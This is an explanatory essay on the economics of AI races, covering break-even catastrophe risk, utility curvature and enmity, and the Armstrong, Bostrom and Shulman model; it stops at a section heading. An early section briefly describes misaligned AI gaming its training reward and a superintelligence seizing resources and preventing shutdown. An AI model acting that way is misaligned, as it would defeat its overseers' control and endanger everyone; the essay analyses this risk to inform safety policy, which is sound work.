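# AI catastrophe as a loss shared by the winner and the losers of an AI race

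## The race, its three outcomes and the utility curve

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states try to build very powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Supporters of racing expect that whoever first controls such a system will gain enough economic and military power to dominate everyone else. But a developer in a hurry cuts safety work, and an unsafe system could escape human control. Unlike most races, an AI race could therefore end in a shared catastrophe that ruins the winner along with the losers.

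Researchers who model AI races disagree about whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe should slow anyone down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that if the catastrophe would be severe enough, a moratorium is in a state's own interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. The disagreement matters in practice. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said within days of each other that AI development needs to slow down, but competition and the profit motive stood in the way of their doing it together, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

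### Why speed competes with safety

Safety work takes time. A careful developer tests a system for dangerous abilities, releases it in stages and holds it back when a test goes badly. A rival who skips these steps gets ahead. Tan calls the delay from checking that an AI's behaviour matches human goals an "alignment tax".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a simple version of the argument. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI lasts half as long before the next one replaces it, so researchers have half the time to study it or use it for safety work. Less safety research gets done at every level of capability, and the developer knows less when it reaches the dangerous levels. Testing is also much less useful if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a test reveals a danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026),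 in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race takes money as well as time from safety research and makes it harder for rivals to work on safety together.

One serious reply is that slower progress in AI may also slow progress in safety, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and those systems can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the common arguments for racing. It shows that a pause improves safety less than its length suggests. But it doesn't refute the halving argument, which concerns how much safety work gets done at each level of capability, regardless of how quickly AI reaches that level.

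The safety problem here is misalignment. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's rough definition, an AI system is aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend, and misaligned otherwise. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways a developer can unintentionally end up with a misaligned system. First, much AI training gives the system a reward score and strengthens whatever raised it. The score only approximates what the designers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to raise it. Second, many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so trainers cannot tell from that behaviour which goal the system has, and it may act quite differently once it is in use.

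Such a failure becomes a catastrophe if the system is powerful enough. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. Even without hostility towards anyone, it might use up things that people need to live.

This chain of events harms the developer too, because owning the system helps only while it does what its owner wants, and here it no longer does. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the same point about the hasty winner, listing extinction and permanent disempowerment among the risks that winners and losers both face. The likelihood of any of this is disputed, and Rendall and colleagues say it is not a foregone conclusion. Because of this disagreement, race models leave the probability of catastrophe, written q, as a variable.

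### Three ways a race can end

Roussel and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes for a state in the race. In a safe win, the state finishes first and its AI stays under control. In a safe loss, the rival finishes first and its AI stays under control. In a shared catastrophe, safety fails and everyone is ruined, regardless of who was ahead.

Each outcome has a numerical value. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If W is 0.7, the loser keeps 0.3, perhaps because some benefits of the winner's technology spill over. The loss from a catastrophe, C, can be larger than 1, so a state can lose more in the race than it could have won. This makes sense for modelling extinction, since a state that enters a race already has a population and a future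 to lose.

A safe loss falls between the other two outcomes, and how close it is to each depends partly on attitude. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and on officials who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Such officials have high enmity, the measure of how close losing is to being as bad as catastrophe.

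The alternative to racing is restraint, either by pausing or by developing at a safe pace. If both sides hold back, each keeps some share, m, of what was at stake. If only one side holds back, its rival may still build an unsafe AI, which would ruin the cautious side too.

### Shared and private losses

The last point distinguishes the shared catastrophe from the losses in most earlier work on technology races. Tan notes that in the standard economics of research races, a firm whose project fails loses at most what it put in. The first formal model of an AI race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, already included a disaster that struck everyone, but a large family of later models, by The Anh Han of Teesside University and co-authors, starts from a private loss.

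*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing through a fixed number of development steps towards a large prize. In each round a team plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs money and advances at speed 1, while unsafe play is free and advances at a higher speed, s. Teams also earn a smaller market income each round, which they split in proportion to speed. Unsafe play risks a setback that wipes out everything the team has earned. The probability of a setback rises with the share of rounds the team has played unsafe, up to a maximum p for a team that never plays safe. If an unsafe team has a setback, a safe opponent keeps its own earnings.

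Teams in this model copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate, so a strategy spreads when it earns more. In a short race, the prize is much larger than the market income. Two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it and reach it s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. The safe pair therefore does better when (1 − p) × s is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s. If unsafe play is one and a half times as fast, the safe pair does better when the risk is above 33%.

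If teams copy each other, p must be far above 33% to produce safe behaviour. Safety tends to spread only if it earns more than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe team loses the whole prize to an unsafe opponent. So p must be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% at the same speed. When p is between 33% and 78%, the teams would all do better by playing safe, but they drift into unsafe play.

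In a supplement, Han and colleagues let the setback hit the safe team as well. In short races the thresholds do not move. The safe team had already lost the prize to its faster rival and had next to nothing left to lose. In long races, where the market income matters most, sharing the loss makes unsafe play *more* common. Consider a team that plays safe at first and then copies its rival's last move. With an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and no chance of anyone detecting unsafe play, their formulas favour this strategy over constant recklessness once the risk passes 25% if the loss is private, and only once it passes 50% if both teams bear it in full. (The formulas and the first two values are theirs; the arithmetic is not.)

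This counterintuitive result arises because the reckless team stood to lose all its earnings in both versions. Sharing the loss added nothing to that team's risk but removed the safe team's protection, so teams had less reason to be cautious. A shared loss therefore encourages more caution than no loss at all, but less than a loss of the same size that falls only on the reckless team.

These models also cap a team's loss at what it has earned in the race, which is far less than ruin. Later work in the same family keeps this cap. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies who competes with whom and finds much less unsafe play when a few competitors have far more connections than the rest, but a disaster in its model still takes only the gains of those who ran the risk.

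In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of the game online, with a maximum private risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe. The best predictor of unsafe play was the opponent having just played unsafe, and people who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis, done after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. The study included no collective risk, which the researchers list as a limitation, so it doesn't show how people would play if a setback ruined both sides.

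### Utility and its curvature

A racer who does calculate needs to weigh a good chance of winning against a small chance of ruin, and the usual tool is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person or state concerned. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For a racer, the outcomes are the safe win, the safe loss and the shared catastrophe, and q is the probability of the shared catastrophe.

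Utility need not rise in step with money or power. It is concave if each further unit adds less than the one before, as when a first $1,000 pays the rent and a tenth goes into savings. Economists often use a formula called constant-relative-risk-aversion utility:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), and u(x) = ln x when γ = 1.

Here x is wealth, or whatever else is at stake, and γ is the curvature. At γ = 0 the curve is a straight line and a dollar is always worth the same. At γ = 1 the curve is logarithmic, and doubling one's wealth halves the value of the next dollar. At γ = 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter. (Utilities come out negative when γ is above 1. This is harmless, since only comparisons between options matter.)

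Suppose someone has $1,000 to last the month and can bet $500 of it on a fair coin. They end up with $500 or $1,500, which is $1,000 on average. With γ = 0, they do not care whether they take the bet. With γ = 1, the bet's expected utility is half of ln 500 plus half of ln 1,500, or about 6.76. That is the utility of having $866 for certain, so they would pay up to $134 to get out of the bet. With γ = 2, the bet is worth only $750 to them. "Constant relative" means that the same percentages hold for someone with $1 million who bets half of it.

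Because the utility curve is concave, going from half the prize to all of it adds less utility than getting the first half did, which favours settling for a share. The curve also steepens as x approaches zero, and when γ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit. Anyone who applies the formula to a catastrophe therefore has to decide how much the catastrophe leaves behind. This choice affects the break-even risk, the value of q at which racing and restraint are equally good.

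### Two games

Expected utility describes one racer's gamble, but the odds depend on what the other racer does. Game theory handles this with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would both rather be together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, even though in each case one friend would have preferred the other shop.

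Arguments about AI races often use two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to present the view of those who favour racing, with A's payoff first in each cell. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
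| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although both would get 3 by holding back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and neither side has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because the other gains by breaking it.

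Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs flatter racing. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because a winner may not get to dominate anyone. Racing alone then merely ties with mutual restraint. Lower it once more, to 2, a step they do not take, and the result is a coordination game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
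|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice is to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on trust. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A treaty is much more likely to work here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a side that believes the other will comply has no reason to cheat.

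The risk of a shared catastrophe makes racing less valuable, so it could in principle turn the first game into the second. But it also makes restraint less valuable when a rival races anyway, because the rival's AI can ruin both, and this effect favors racing. How much does the risk to the winner reduce the value of racing, and does that change what racers do?

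## How a shared catastrophe changes the expected utility of racing

When a catastrophe would harm the winner and losers alike, the expected utility of racing is the value of a safe race multiplied by the chance that the race ends safely. A 10% chance of catastrophe therefore reduces the value of both winning and losing by 10%, whereas a risk that fell only on losers would not reduce the value of winning. Whether a 10% reduction makes racing worse than restraint depends on how much better than restraint a safe race would be, and concave utility makes that margin small.

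### The break-even risk

A racer expects to win with probability w if no catastrophe occurs. A safe win brings a share h of what is at stake, a safe loss brings a smaller share l, and mutual restraint brings a share m. The catastrophe has a utility of 0, which is an arbitrary starting point, so u(x) is how much better a share of x is than the catastrophe.

If the race ends safely, its expected utility is

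G = w·u(h) + (1 − w)·u(l).

It ends safely with probability 1 − q and is otherwise worth nothing, so racing is worth (1 − q)G. Restraint is worth u(m). The two are equal at the break-even risk:

q* = 1 − u(m)/G.

The racer does better by racing when q is below q*, and by holding back when q is above it. For example, if a safe race is worth 25% more than restraint, q* is 20%. If a safe race is worth less than restraint, q* is negative, and the racer should hold back even if the AI is certain to be safe.

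*The Tragedy of Productivity* raises the possibility that the expected utility of winning is negative even for the victor. If catastrophe has a utility of 0, no gamble has a negative value, but (1 − q)·u(h) can still fall below u(m), in which case even a racer who is certain to win should hold back.

The formula assumes that catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. Racers who think they are more careful than their rivals would use a smaller q in the winning term than in the losing one.

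Restraint may be dangerous too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the choice is between two risky paths, since without superintelligence people go on dying of disease and old age, and other new technologies may threaten everyone. If restraint carries its own chance r of an equally bad outcome, racing is better when

(1 − q)/(1 − r) > u(m)/G.

The catastrophe affects the choice between racing and restraint only through the ratio of their survival chances. If racing carries a 20% risk and restraint a 10% risk, the ratio is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. It would be the same if racing carried an 11% risk and restraint carried none. If the two risks are equal, the ratio is 1 and the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, however bad it is.

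### A worked example

Suppose a safe win brings 100, mutual restraint 50 and a safe loss 10, and the catastrophe is as bad as getting 1. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published model. If the catastrophe has utility zero, the utility of a share x is x − 1 when utility is linear, ln x when it is logarithmic, and 1 − 1/x when γ is 2. The table also includes γ = 1.5, which is about the value studies find in people, according to the forum post *modifying jones ai dilemma model*.

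| Utility | Win (100) | Restraint (50) | Loss (10) | q*, certain to win | q*, 90% likely to win | q*, 60% likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | 99 | 49 | 9 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 22.2% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 4.605 | 3.912 | 2.303 | 15.1% | 10.6% | refuses |
| γ = 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.37 | 4.6% | 2.3% | refuses |
| γ = 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.0% | 0.1% | refuses |

For a logarithmic racer with a 90% chance of winning, G is 0.9 × 4.605 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 4.375. Restraint is worth 3.912, so q* is 1 − 3.912/4.375, or 10.6%.

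A safe win always brings twice as much as restraint. That makes it about twice as good under linear utility, but only 18% better under logarithmic utility and 1% better with γ = 2. A catastrophe would take away everything either option offered, so a racer with strongly concave utility would be risking nearly all the utility it could ever have for a small gain.

Published estimates of q fall on both sides of most of these figures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and uses 25% as a cautious lower case. It also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Roussel and colleagues put the risk from racing at 15%. At 75%, every racer in the table should hold back. At 15%, a racer who is 90% likely to win should race only if its utility is linear.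 At 5%, that racer should also race if its utility is logarithmic, but not if γ = 1.5.

The table also shows that the shared loss changes the decision mainly for confident leaders, who would race if AI were safe. At a 60% chance of winning, the three concave racers would refuse even without a risk of catastrophe, because they might lose. Without that risk, a logarithmic racer needs at least a 70% chance of winning before racing beats restraint, a racer with γ = 2 needs 89%, and a linear racer needs 44%. In an evenly matched contest, the shared loss can therefore change the choice only of racers whose utility is close to linear. However, two rivals can both be confident, each believing that it is 90% likely to win.

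### The winner's part of the loss

Most of the expected utility loss from a catastrophe comes from the cases in which the racer would have won. For the logarithmic racer with a 90% chance of winning, the catastrophe lowers expected utility by q × 4.375. Of this, q × 4.145 comes from cases in which the racer would have won, and only q × 0.230 from cases in which it would have lost. An analyst who counted only the losing cases would underestimate the loss by a factor of about 19.

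If a calculation mistakenly treats catastrophe as wiping out only the value of losing the race safely, racing is worth 4.145 even when catastrophe is certain. That is more than the 3.912 restraint is worth, so the racer would race at any level of risk. With the shared loss counted in full, the same racer should stop racing once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10.6%.

With linear utility, the winner's share of the expected loss from catastrophe is even larger, at 99%, because the winner has much more to lose than the loser. With γ = 2 it is 91%. Curvature narrows the utility gap between winning and losing, so it spreads the loss more evenly between the two outcomes. But with a 90% chance of winning, the winner's share is by far the larger in every case.

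### Larger prizes and worse alternatives

Supporters of racing often cite the size of the prize, but how much it matters depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however large the prize. With γ = 2, the utility of a win in the example approaches 1 as the prize grows, while restraint gives 0.98. So q* cannot exceed 2%, even for a racer certain to win an infinite prize.

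If the catastrophe is as bad as receiving a share k, no prize can justify a risk above (k/m)^(γ − 1). In the example, this ceiling is 14% for γ = 1.5 and 0.04% for γ = 3.

Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can justify any risk short of certain ruin. But the prize has to grow very fast as the risk rises. A side that is certain to win the race would need a prize of 2,500 instead of 100 to justify a 50% risk, because the logarithm of the prize has to be twice the logarithm of 50.

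The restraint share has a much larger effect. Suppose holding back brings only 5, perhaps because the terms of an agreement are very unfavourable. A certain winner would then accept a 19% risk with γ = 2, up from 1%, and a 65% risk with logarithmic utility, up from 15%. The racer with a 60% chance of winning, who refused before, would now accept a 16% risk with γ = 2 and a 56% risk with logarithmic utility. Restraint now brings less than the 10 from a safe loss, so only fear of the catastrophe still holds racers back.

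For a racer with concave utility, then, a good alternative to racing is a stronger deterrent than a smaller prize. If the leading state has no interest in an agreement, the state behind it could offer concessions until joining becomes worthwhile, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of AI chips that can prove how their owners are using them. In the formula, these concessions raise the leader's m.

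### Placing the catastrophe on the scale

The example treats catastrophe as no worse than being left with 1% of the winner's prize. That is an assumption, and the results depend on it. If the catastrophe is as bad as a share of 0.1 instead, the risk that a racer with a 90% chance of winning will accept changes as follows:

| Utility | Catastrophe like a share of 1 | Catastrophe like a share of 0.1 |
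|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| Logarithmic | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| γ = 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Lowering the value of the catastrophe from 1 to 0.1 makes little difference under linear utility, because both are tiny next to a prize of 100. With γ = 2, the same change cuts the tolerated risk tenfold, because the utility curve is steep near zero. If the catastrophe were as bad as a share of zero, racers with γ of 1 or more would accept no risk. This result comes from the utility formula. People accept small risks of death for higher incomes, so a realistic scale has to put death a finite distance below ordinary life.

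Published models differ in how bad they make catastrophe relative to winning or losing safely. Roussel and colleagues let the loss from catastrophe exceed the gain from a safe win, arguing that a model would otherwise treat losing control of AI as no worse than subordination to a rival. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, sets the payoff at −1 for catastrophe, 0 for losing safely, and π for winning, where π can differ between racers. Economists can also infer how bad catastrophe is from how much money people accept for taking small risks of death, as Jones does in the model described below.

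None of this changes how likely a racer must be to win for a perfectly safe race to be better than restraint. In the example, those thresholds of 70% and 89% depend only on the utilities of winning, losing and restraint.

### From curvature to enmity

Many race models have no utility curve. They describe a racer's attitude to losing with a single number, usually enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman: 1 for the winner, 1 − e for a loser, and 0 for everyone in a disaster. Enmity is therefore

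e = (u(h) − u(l)) / u(h).

The shares in the example give an enmity of 0.91 with linear utility, 0.50 with logarithmic utility and 0.09 with γ = 2. The loser gets 10 in every case. With linear utility, 10 is nearly as bad as 1, because both are far from 100. With γ = 2, most of the gain in utility comes from going from 1 to 10, and going from 10 to 100 adds little.

Enmity is also a break-even risk. Suppose a racer can either accept a certain, safe loss or gamble on a race it will win unless catastrophe strikes. The two options have equal expected utility when the risk of catastrophe is 1 − u(l)/u(h), which is e. To avoid losing, the linear racer would accept a risk of up to 91%, the logarithmic racer up to 50%, and the racer with γ = 2 only up to 9%.

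Polborn's π is a similar measure, the highest ratio of the chance of catastrophe to the chance of winning that a racer would accept rather than lose for certain. In the example, π is 10, 1 and 0.1 for the three utilities. Polborn illustrates a π of 0 with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Compton's first reaction was that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending mankind. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

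Racers with concave utility have low enmity only if the loser keeps something worth having. If the loser's share falls from 10 to 2, enmity rises to 0.99 with linear utility, 0.85 with logarithmic utility and 0.49 with γ = 2. If it falls to 1, the level of the catastrophe, enmity is 1 at every curvature. An official with strongly concave utility can therefore still see losing as no better than catastrophe if they expect a rival's victory to mean conquest.

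Making it worse to lose the race can discourage or encourage racing, depending on what the rival would otherwise do. If both sides would otherwise hold back, a racer can lose only by racing, so a worse outcome for the loser makes racing less attractive. With logarithmic utility and a 90% chance of winning, lowering the loser's share to 1 cuts the risk of catastrophe a racer will tolerate from 10.6% to 5.6%. But if the rival is going to race anyway, holding back makes losing more likely, so a worse outcome for the loser makes racing more attractive.

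### Jones's single decision-maker

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. His model does not include a race. One planner decides for everyone and gives each person's utility equal weight.

Jones sets the utility of death at zero and infers the utility of life from what people pay for safety. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. These values also determine how bad a catastrophe is on the scale used above, though Jones does not make the conversion. With γ = 2, death is as bad as living on a seventh of today's consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With logarithmic utility, it is as bad as living on about $100 a year.

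In Jones's simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed risk of killing everyone. Since a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 10% gain in consumption justifies a risk of at most 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. If the risk is 2%, society should not use the AI, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

At a risk of 1% a year, society should start using AI. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable, and society should stop once it is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, society reaches that point after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With γ = 2, it does so after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. Jones says the annual risks of 1% and 2% are made up.

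The second model replaces the annual risk of extinction with a single one. Society either adopts AI and faces that risk immediately, or continues without AI at 2% growth a year. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the utility of life without AI to the utility of life with it. This has the same form as q*, with ordinary growth in place of restraint and successful AI in place of G.

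| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

As in the worked example, an infinite prize justifies little more risk than a large one once γ reaches 2. In Jones's formula for the infinite case, with γ = 2 and death as bad as living on a seventh of today's consumption, the highest acceptable risk would be one in seven, or 14%, if the economy didn't grow without AI. But ordinary growth would deliver half of the possible gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

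The main exception, shown in the last column, is the case where AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The acceptable risk with γ = 2 then rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. Jones describes longer lives as being in the same units as extinction risk.

Bostrom counts only years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If q is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises their life expectancy when (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any q below 97%. The calculation leaves out the loss of future generations.

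These high figures are a stronger argument against never building the technology than they are for racing, because a racer's alternative is often to build it later and more safely. Suppose restraint delayed superintelligence by five years and made it perfectly safe. If people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, about 12% would die while waiting, and the rest would then have 1,400 years. With Bostrom's numbers, the break-even risk would drop from 97% to about 11%. (Bostrom also models delay, but this case is not in the paper.) It drops because most of the extra life would come with or without racing, and racing would only bring it sooner.

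The same point applies to Jones's table, which compares AI with no AI. A racer should accept less risk than the table indicates if holding back would still lead to most of the benefits, and more if it expects its rival to seize them.

### Curved utility in models of a race

Most race models give each outcome a fixed payoff without specifying how that payoff depends on wealth or power. Polborn's π and the payoffs used by Roussel and colleagues are examples. These payoffs can include any amount of risk aversion, but they don't show how the choice would change if the prize doubled or the loser kept more.

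Aarne and Petrie come closer. They give mutual restraint a value of 1 and both catastrophe and losing a value of 0. An agreement to hold back is then stable if

U(W) × (1 − q) × w < 1,

where U(W) is the value of winning and w is the chance that the side which breaks the agreement first goes on to win. This is the break-even formula with the loser's term removed. They suggest that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources linearly, and near 1 if states were mostly indifferent to gains beyond what they already have. They settle on 1.5 as a reasonable upper limit. With the shares in the worked example, 1.5 corresponds to a γ of about a half, which is less curvature than logarithmic utility has. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, an agreement is then stable as long as the first side to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning.

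Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat losing the race without an AI catastrophe as equal to the catastrophe itself, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. They expect that correcting this would make breaking the agreement somewhat more tempting. In the worked example, too, the gamble is better if the loser keeps something of value.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits from increasingly advanced technology until a disaster permanently ends all profits. If its rival's technology doesn't change, a firm gains by advancing as long as the percentage growth in its own profits exceeds the risk of disaster. This is the break-even formula for one small step. A step that raises a firm's payoff by 3% is worth a risk of just under 3%. Concave utility would lower that figure, because a 3% rise in profits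 would add less than 3% to utility. The firms in the model are risk-neutral, but competition can still lead them to take too much risk. Fudenberg and Koh mention earlier work by Koh and Sanguanmoo on AI firms with different degrees of risk aversion, but that work concerns regulation and doesn't model competition.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, appears to contain the only race model that uses curved utility directly. It puts Jones's utility function into a race between two teams like the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. Each team chooses how much AI to use. Each unit adds 10% to consumption and about 1% to the risk of extinction. The team that gets further wins, and the loser receives a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption.

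In Currie's main example, the loser receives 70% of what the winner gets, and the team that starts behind would need 1.8 extra units of AI use to overtake, which would add about 1.8% to the risk of catastrophe. With logarithmic utility, the gain from having 100% instead of 70% is the same however rich the two teams are, but the loss from a catastrophe grows as they get richer. At some level of wealth, overtaking is no longer worth the risk, so the leader keeps increasing its own AI use until the follower reaches that level and gives up.

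The race stops only when consumption has grown about a million-fold, with a 25% chance of survival. A planner with the same utility would stop when consumption had grown 55-fold, with a 67% chance of survival. (The draft prints these chances as 0.25% and 0.67%, but its formulas give 25% and 67%.) Expected utility is 4.9 in the race, compared with 6.7 for the planner's choice and 6 without AI, so both teams would have been better off if AI had never existed.

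Currie reports these numbers only for logarithmic utility but gives a formula for other curvatures. At γ = 2, with everything else the same, the formula gives a 12% risk of extinction instead of 75%. That is still nearly three times the 4% that Jones's planner, a single decision-maker with the same utility function, would accept. The true gap may be wider, because the formula leaves out the extra growth that the follower would gain by using more AI to overtake.

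## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of safety in a race

Currie adapted the race model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the break-even calculations above, racers face a fixed catastrophe probability q and decide whether to race. In this model, every team races, and q depends on how much safety the teams give up to get ahead. The model therefore shows how far the fear of a shared catastrophe keeps racers careful once a race is under way.

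### The rules

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because nobody uses their AI.

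As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0, where e is the enmity derived from the utility curve.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest possible team by dropping a little over half its precautions, provided the strongest team is completely safe. If μ is 10, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

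Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in safety levels. They suggest that teams could reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. The result depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

### No information

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

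If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, es. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

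The probability of catastrophe is then q = 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and q is 0.

For two teams with logarithmic utility, e is 0.5 in the earlier worked example. If μ is also 0.5, s is 0.5 in equilibrium. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by two percentage points. Each point is worth 0.0025, so the team gains 0.005. It also loses 0.01 × 1/2, which is 0.005.

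The factor of 1/n explains why a disaster that would ruin everyone restrains the teams so weakly. A team weights the danger of its own AI by its chance of winning, because if it loses, the outcome depends on a rival's precautions. With ten teams, each team counts only a tenth of the risk it adds. Each team also ignores the harm its AI would do to the others.

The teams gain nothing by cutting safety, because they all cut it equally and each still wins with probability 1/n. In the example, each team has an expected utility of 0.375, compared with 0.75 if both were completely safe.

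### Public information

If all teams can see each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it may have to take large risks to stay ahead. Its safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the runner-up.

To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses safety Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e.

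Suppose the two capabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. With logarithmic utility, the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.3 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety of nearly 0.2, which is better for it than the 0.15 it would get by losing. With γ = 2, the enmity is 0.09, and the leader can be completely safe. The runner-up could overtake it only by accepting a risk of just over 10%. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.9 to the runner-up, so it would rather lose safely, which is worth 0.91.

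For two teams, averaging over all possible leads gives

q = 1 − μ/(3e) if μ is below e, and q = e/μ − e²/(3μ²) otherwise.

(The second expression is a simplified form of the one in the paper.)

### Private information

In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A stronger team then chooses more safety:

s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

For two teams this is c/(1 + e). A strong team takes the danger of its own AI seriously because it expects to win, while a weak team hardly ever wins and so loses almost nothing by being reckless. With μ at 0.5, a team whose capability is 0.05 beats its rival only 10% of the time, so it counts only a tenth of any risk it adds. The weakest teams take almost no precautions. Slightly stronger teams have to cut safety to stay ahead of them, which puts the same pressure on the teams above, up to the strongest.

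The strongest team still wins, so the catastrophe probability for two teams is

q = 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ is below 1 + e, and q = (1 + e)²/(3μ²) otherwise.

### Disaster risk at different curvatures

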